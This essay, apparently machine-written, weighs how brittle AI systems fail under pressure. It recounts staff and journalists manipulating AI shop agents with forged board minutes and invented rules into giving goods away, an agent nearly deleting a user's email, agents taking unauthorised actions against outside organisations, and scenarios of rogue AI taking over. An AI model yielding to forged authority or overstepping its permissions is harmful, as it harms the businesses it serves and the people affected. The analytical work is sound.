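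An order can also fail even when the AI isn't seeking influence. Suppose a minister tells an automated border force to cease all operations. Its software accepts commands only for one sector at a time, and only from a list of officers, most of whom have retired, so it rejects the order and continues its patrols. Being bad at handling new situations makes the system harder to stop here, because it can't recognise an unusual order as legitimate. The minister might then send technicians to disconnect the machines. If the border force has no prepared response to technicians, it loses control unless it can find a way to resist methods it hasn't met before.

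OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside organisations, so the assumption that AI systems obey does not always hold for current ones.

### Attempts to outwit AI-run shops

Few experiments test how AI systems respond when people deliberately confront them with odd situations. The best known began in 2025, when Anthropic, working with the start-up Andon Labs, put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed "Claudius", chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people did the physical work.

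Anthropic reported that its employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous items, but they talked it into discounts and free goods. After one employee requested a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days, and it lost money overall.

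A second version used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company also gave Claudius better tools, such as customer records and a display of what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. These checks were among the most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, although Anthropic hadn't trained a model to be a shopkeeper or added any defences against tricks.

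Another AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thought Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

Both agents still made mistakes in unfamiliar situations. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment, then offered the employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for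 the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member, Mihir, was the new chief executive, and people had to restore Seymour Cash to the role.

Claudius therefore did improvise. Nobody had given it a procedure for handling shoplifting, and it came up with two new responses, both bad. To withstand opposition, a system must be able to judge whether its new ideas are good as well as produce them.

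In November 2025 Anthropic let *The Wall Street Journal* try the shopkeeper, Claudius, in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima carried, writes that the first version followed its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them needed more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

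After a week the journalists got the newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge. It refused to lower prices until a reporter produced forged documents, including minutes of a board meeting that had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history might have made Claudius lose track of its goals. Anthropic also noted that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use.

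Armies and banks have dealt with forged orders for centuries, using codes, signatures and calls back to the sender. The designer of an automated police force could require a cryptographic signature on every command, which would prevent rebels from stopping it with a forged order even if the AI were no better at judging documents. How exposed the system remains to other tricks then depends on how quickly it is retrained. If opponents find ten new tricks a month and each takes three months to fix, about 30 will work at any time, and opponents will keep using those. A shop can withstand this, but a police force might not if even one trick makes it stand down during a revolt.

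Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. It leased a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders wanted to find out what an AI manager can't handle. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay.

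When a reporter from NBC News (2026) asked for a discount on a candle, Luna refused, whereas Claudius would have agreed. Luna then asked which candle the reporter wanted, but the candle had no label. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes seemingly random stock, with far too many candles and no price tags. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the attendance policy itself but forgot it until someone told it to look it up.

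A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, had similar trouble. Mona arranged electricity, hired staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But Landymore (2026) writes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that in about its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on one-off set-up costs. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, which an Andon Labs employee blamed on its limited memory of past orders. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff told it that the eggs would probably explode, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

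These later businesses are weaker evidence about opposition than the newsroom trial, because few people seem to have tried hard to defeat them. Most of their known failures involve memory and everyday judgement. The businesses also show that a badly run organisation can survive if someone keeps funding it. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs.

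The office experiment also showed that opposition can fade without any response. Anthropic's employees could have kept fooling Claudius without risk, but after several months most had lost interest. An AI-run shop had come to seem "surprisingly normal", and Anthropic turned to the journalists partly because its own staff had stopped trying so hard.

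## What happens when systems that cannot improvise meet a shock

When Anthropic's AI shopkeeper made a mistake, people could step in, and nobody went without food in the meantime. A city whose AI systems run its water supply is more vulnerable. The systems' inability to improvise shouldn't reassure the people who depend on them, because people who no longer do the work may also be unable to handle an event that the systems can't handle.

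### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at about the same time. Christiano expects the worst case during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It has four steps:

1. A local shock puts a few automated systems in conditions that their training didn't cover, and they fail.
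2. Their failures turn the local shock into a larger disturbance.
3. The disturbance pushes more systems further from familiar conditions, and they fail too.
4. People can't take over. Many of them also fail, out of fear or because the usual incentives have broken down.

For example, a flood might close a port. The port's scheduling system might then send ships to the wrong places, supermarkets' ordering systems might respond to shortages by ordering ten times the usual amount, and lorries might queue at warehouses with nothing to load. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure unless society had made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

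How far the failure spreads depends on *R*, the average number of further failures each one directly causes. If *R* stays below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures, including the first. That is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.98. If *R* is 1 or above, failures can spread through the whole network. A society could make its systems slightly more dependent on one another each year and notice little until *R* came close to 1. Christiano has a related worry that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

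AI systems that coped better with unfamiliar conditions would lower *R*, so in this scenario their ability to improvise protects people. Systems can also fail together without one failure causing another if they share a fault, for example because they run on the same model.

In Christiano's version, some of the systems also seek influence. They stop behaving as intended because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating. He considers this the main difference from an ordinary accident, because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of. But brittle systems with no aims of their own could also go through all four steps.

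### When people can take the work back

When a shock makes these systems fail, control can return to people. The systems stop or produce nonsense, and people do the work because only they can. In that case, AI's difficulty with new situations limits how far delegation can go.

But people may have the authority to take over without having the skill, staff or equipment. One possible reason is that operators forget skills they don't practise, as Bainbridge described. The harm could then be lasting even though no AI had gained anything. Although nobody would have chosen the timing, the effect would be like that of a government ordering an agency to shut down its AI overnight.

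Which of these happens depends partly on whether repairs finish before reserves run out. Suppose a fault stops 600 automated pumping stations, the city's tanks hold four days of water, and each repair crew can restart ten stations a day. With 20 crews, the city finishes in three days, before the tanks are empty. If it has cut the crews to four because the stations seldom fail, repairs take 15 days and the tanks run out before they are done.

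Even when recovery is slow, the loss is temporary, since the city has all its water back on the fifteenth day. The loss becomes lasting if the delay destroys the means of repair. Crews need water to drink, and their vans need fuel from pumps that run on electricity. If crews leave the city faster than they restart stations, they may never finish. Recovery also depends on whether they can open valves by hand and find out which stations have stopped without using the system that failed.

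Whether this counts as gradual disempowerment depends partly on the definition. The shock may last only hours, but recovery is impossible because the institution made small cuts over many years, each of which saved money. People would have lost influence over the economy mainly because much of it had stopped working.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash resembles Christiano's steps more closely than most accidents do. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the staffs of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

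Markets were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using manual orders and programs that considered the price.

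High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then resold them to one another repeatedly. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Remaining buy orders fell to less than 1 per cent of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4 per cent, in three minutes, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange.

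By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so staff could assess the situation. Some staff feared a disaster that their strategies "were not designed to handle", and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

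Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier level. The fall had briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), but the main indices closed down only about 3 per cent.

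Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reports that traders told SEC staff they had pulled back because they couldn't tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data were wrong. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next, although $25 million of buying might have stopped the fall. People had restored the market long before anyone could explain the crash, as the SEC needed three months to assemble and analyse the data on share trading.

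The recovery involved little improvisation. Exchange engineers had written the five-second pause in advance, and traders checked their data and returned. But a stock market is unusually easy to repair, because an exchange can stop it for a few seconds without hurting anyone and cancel bad trades in the evening. The operators of an electricity grid or a hospital can't do either. The programs were also much simpler than current AI, and the seller's program followed its instructions. The traders who went back to manual work are a better comparison for a society run by AI, because they couldn't replace the machines even though they were skilled and already at their desks.

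### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

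The failure occurred because the update made the software look for a twenty-first piece of information when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the last field. It concludes that the company should release such updates in stages.

The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods. CrowdStrike uses updates of this type to respond quickly to unfamiliar threats, much as a developer might try to shorten retraining time. Releasing the update to a few customers first would have added some delay but probably spared most of the 8.5 million machines. An institution that adapts faster by testing less can therefore cause the kind of shock it is trying to prepare for.

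People restored the machines, many of them one at a time. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair instructions and scripts. By 24 July more than 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's usual number of Windows installations were online again (CrowdStrike, *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024), and by 29 July about 99 per cent were.

Airlines recovered at very different speeds. On the Monday after the outage, United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200 flights, while Delta cancelled 1,160, according to Fortune (2024). Delta took four days longer to recover than most other big carriers. In a filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta reported 7,000 cancelled flights and estimated a net cost of $500 million. That included $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel.

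Delta told customers that its crews were fully staffed, but that the system that assigns a full crew to each flight was taking the longest to restore. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that the airline had lost track of where its crews were. About 60 per cent of its most important applications, including backups, ran on Windows, and staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta's explanation is partly self-serving, since it was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and Microsoft accused it of deflecting blame. But the account resembles the pumping station case. Delta had kept skilled people, yet it couldn't use them without information from a failed system, and its backups had the same fault.

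An ordinary programming error, not AI, caused the CrowdStrike outage. The company keeps the faulty type of content separate from its AI models. The outage resembles what could happen in a society run by AI because the affected organizations shared a supplier. If most hospitals, airlines and banks rented the same few models, one bad release could stop them all at once.

People regained control, but mostly just until the repairs were finished. The figure of 99 per cent means that nearly all the customers were using the same software again ten days later. This was reasonable, since they still needed protection from attacks. A failure can therefore put people in charge for a week without reversing delegation.

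### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street.

Waymo's cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, explained that the cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and replies came late. Some stranded cars blocked others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also hit mobile networks, and that hundreds of frozen cars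 could be dangerous in an earthquake or fire.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo said most passengers completed their trips before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots.

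This is the closest of the three cases to the arrangement in which AI does routine work and people handle exceptions. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. Two helpers can handle this, and a cautious company might employ five. In a blackout each car asks every ten minutes, which makes 6,000 requests an hour and would require 100 helpers. Five could answer one request in 20. The work needs no rare skill, but there are too few helpers when exceptions that normally arrive one at a time arrive together. A benefits office that keeps six officials for unusual claims would have the same problem in the first month of a recession.

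### Lost control or only an accident?

All three failures were accidents. The systems were working again within days, and people could still change them. Two essays about AI catastrophe describe worse outcomes that don't require a brilliant machine to outwit a competent society.

Ihor Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026) argues that researchers have neglected such outcomes. He thinks most takeover stories are about whether a very intelligent AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation. He would rather ask whether a moderately intelligent one could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly to new technology. Others had described AI that schemes against people, and AI that produces plausible but faulty safety research. Kendiukhov adds AI systems that are only somewhat better than people but succeed because people are careless,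 divided or willing to help them. For instance, a company might reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 per cent.

Most of his real examples are accidents. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's reward, so training made it produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. In both cases, people could still correct the system.

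Kendiukhov goes further by imagining a case in which AI systems and human sympathisers slowly develop a dangerous virus, partly in public, while the people who could stop them are busy or unconvinced. Humans would then have lost control, because warnings would no longer lead to action. But the AI systems in this case can do original scientific work, and the low competence in his title is mostly human. His argument is therefore stronger against the belief that only superintelligence is dangerous than against the belief that AI must be able to handle novelty to be dangerous.

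A commenter on the essay objects that a disaster caused by less capable AI would probably also disrupt the chip factories and laboratories that AI depends on. In his example, AI systems that are good at hacking but bad at maintaining secure code make the internet almost unusable, chip production mostly stops, and people go back to paper. People in that world would be much poorer, but they would run it themselves if enough of them still knew how.

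Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes his median scenario for an AI catastrophe in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). In it, AI progress accelerates, governments and companies know how much is at stake, and everyone makes decisions under time pressure. Each decision is plausible given the decision-maker's incentives, but institutions fail to coordinate, and at least one of several dangers leads to irreversible catastrophe. He compares the mood to Cold War tension combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

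He lists five dangers: a war, misuse by a single country or group, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and rogue AI. People lose control to a machine only in the rogue AI case. If a company or country seizes power, most people lose influence but a few gain it. A war or an engineered pandemic could do lasting harm without giving anyone more control. So the scenario covers more than an accident, but whether humanity as a whole loses control depends on which danger occurs.

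The AI systems Hobbhahn describes are also far from brittle, since by 2027 they can replace top researchers, but the human institutions can't improvise. Governments have no detailed plans for superintelligent AI, and the president has no plan of last resort. This suggests that institutions may need to work out new responses and fail to do so.

One reader replied that an AI failure would probably kill people earlier and change the politics. He thought dozens of deaths in a single incident would be enough. Someone, apparently Hobbhahn, answered that even severe loss of life would look small next to the benefits of AI by then. The three accidents above were too mild to settle this, but regulators did act on one of them. Within five weeks of the flash crash, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any share in the S&P 500 that moved by 10 per cent in five minutes.

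Another reader suggested setting up emergency response teams in advance. He said he had nearly founded one three years earlier, but that funders had declined to pay some $200,000 to $500,000 for it. Such a team could do some of the improvising that institutions can't, as long as the staff and equipment it needed still existed.
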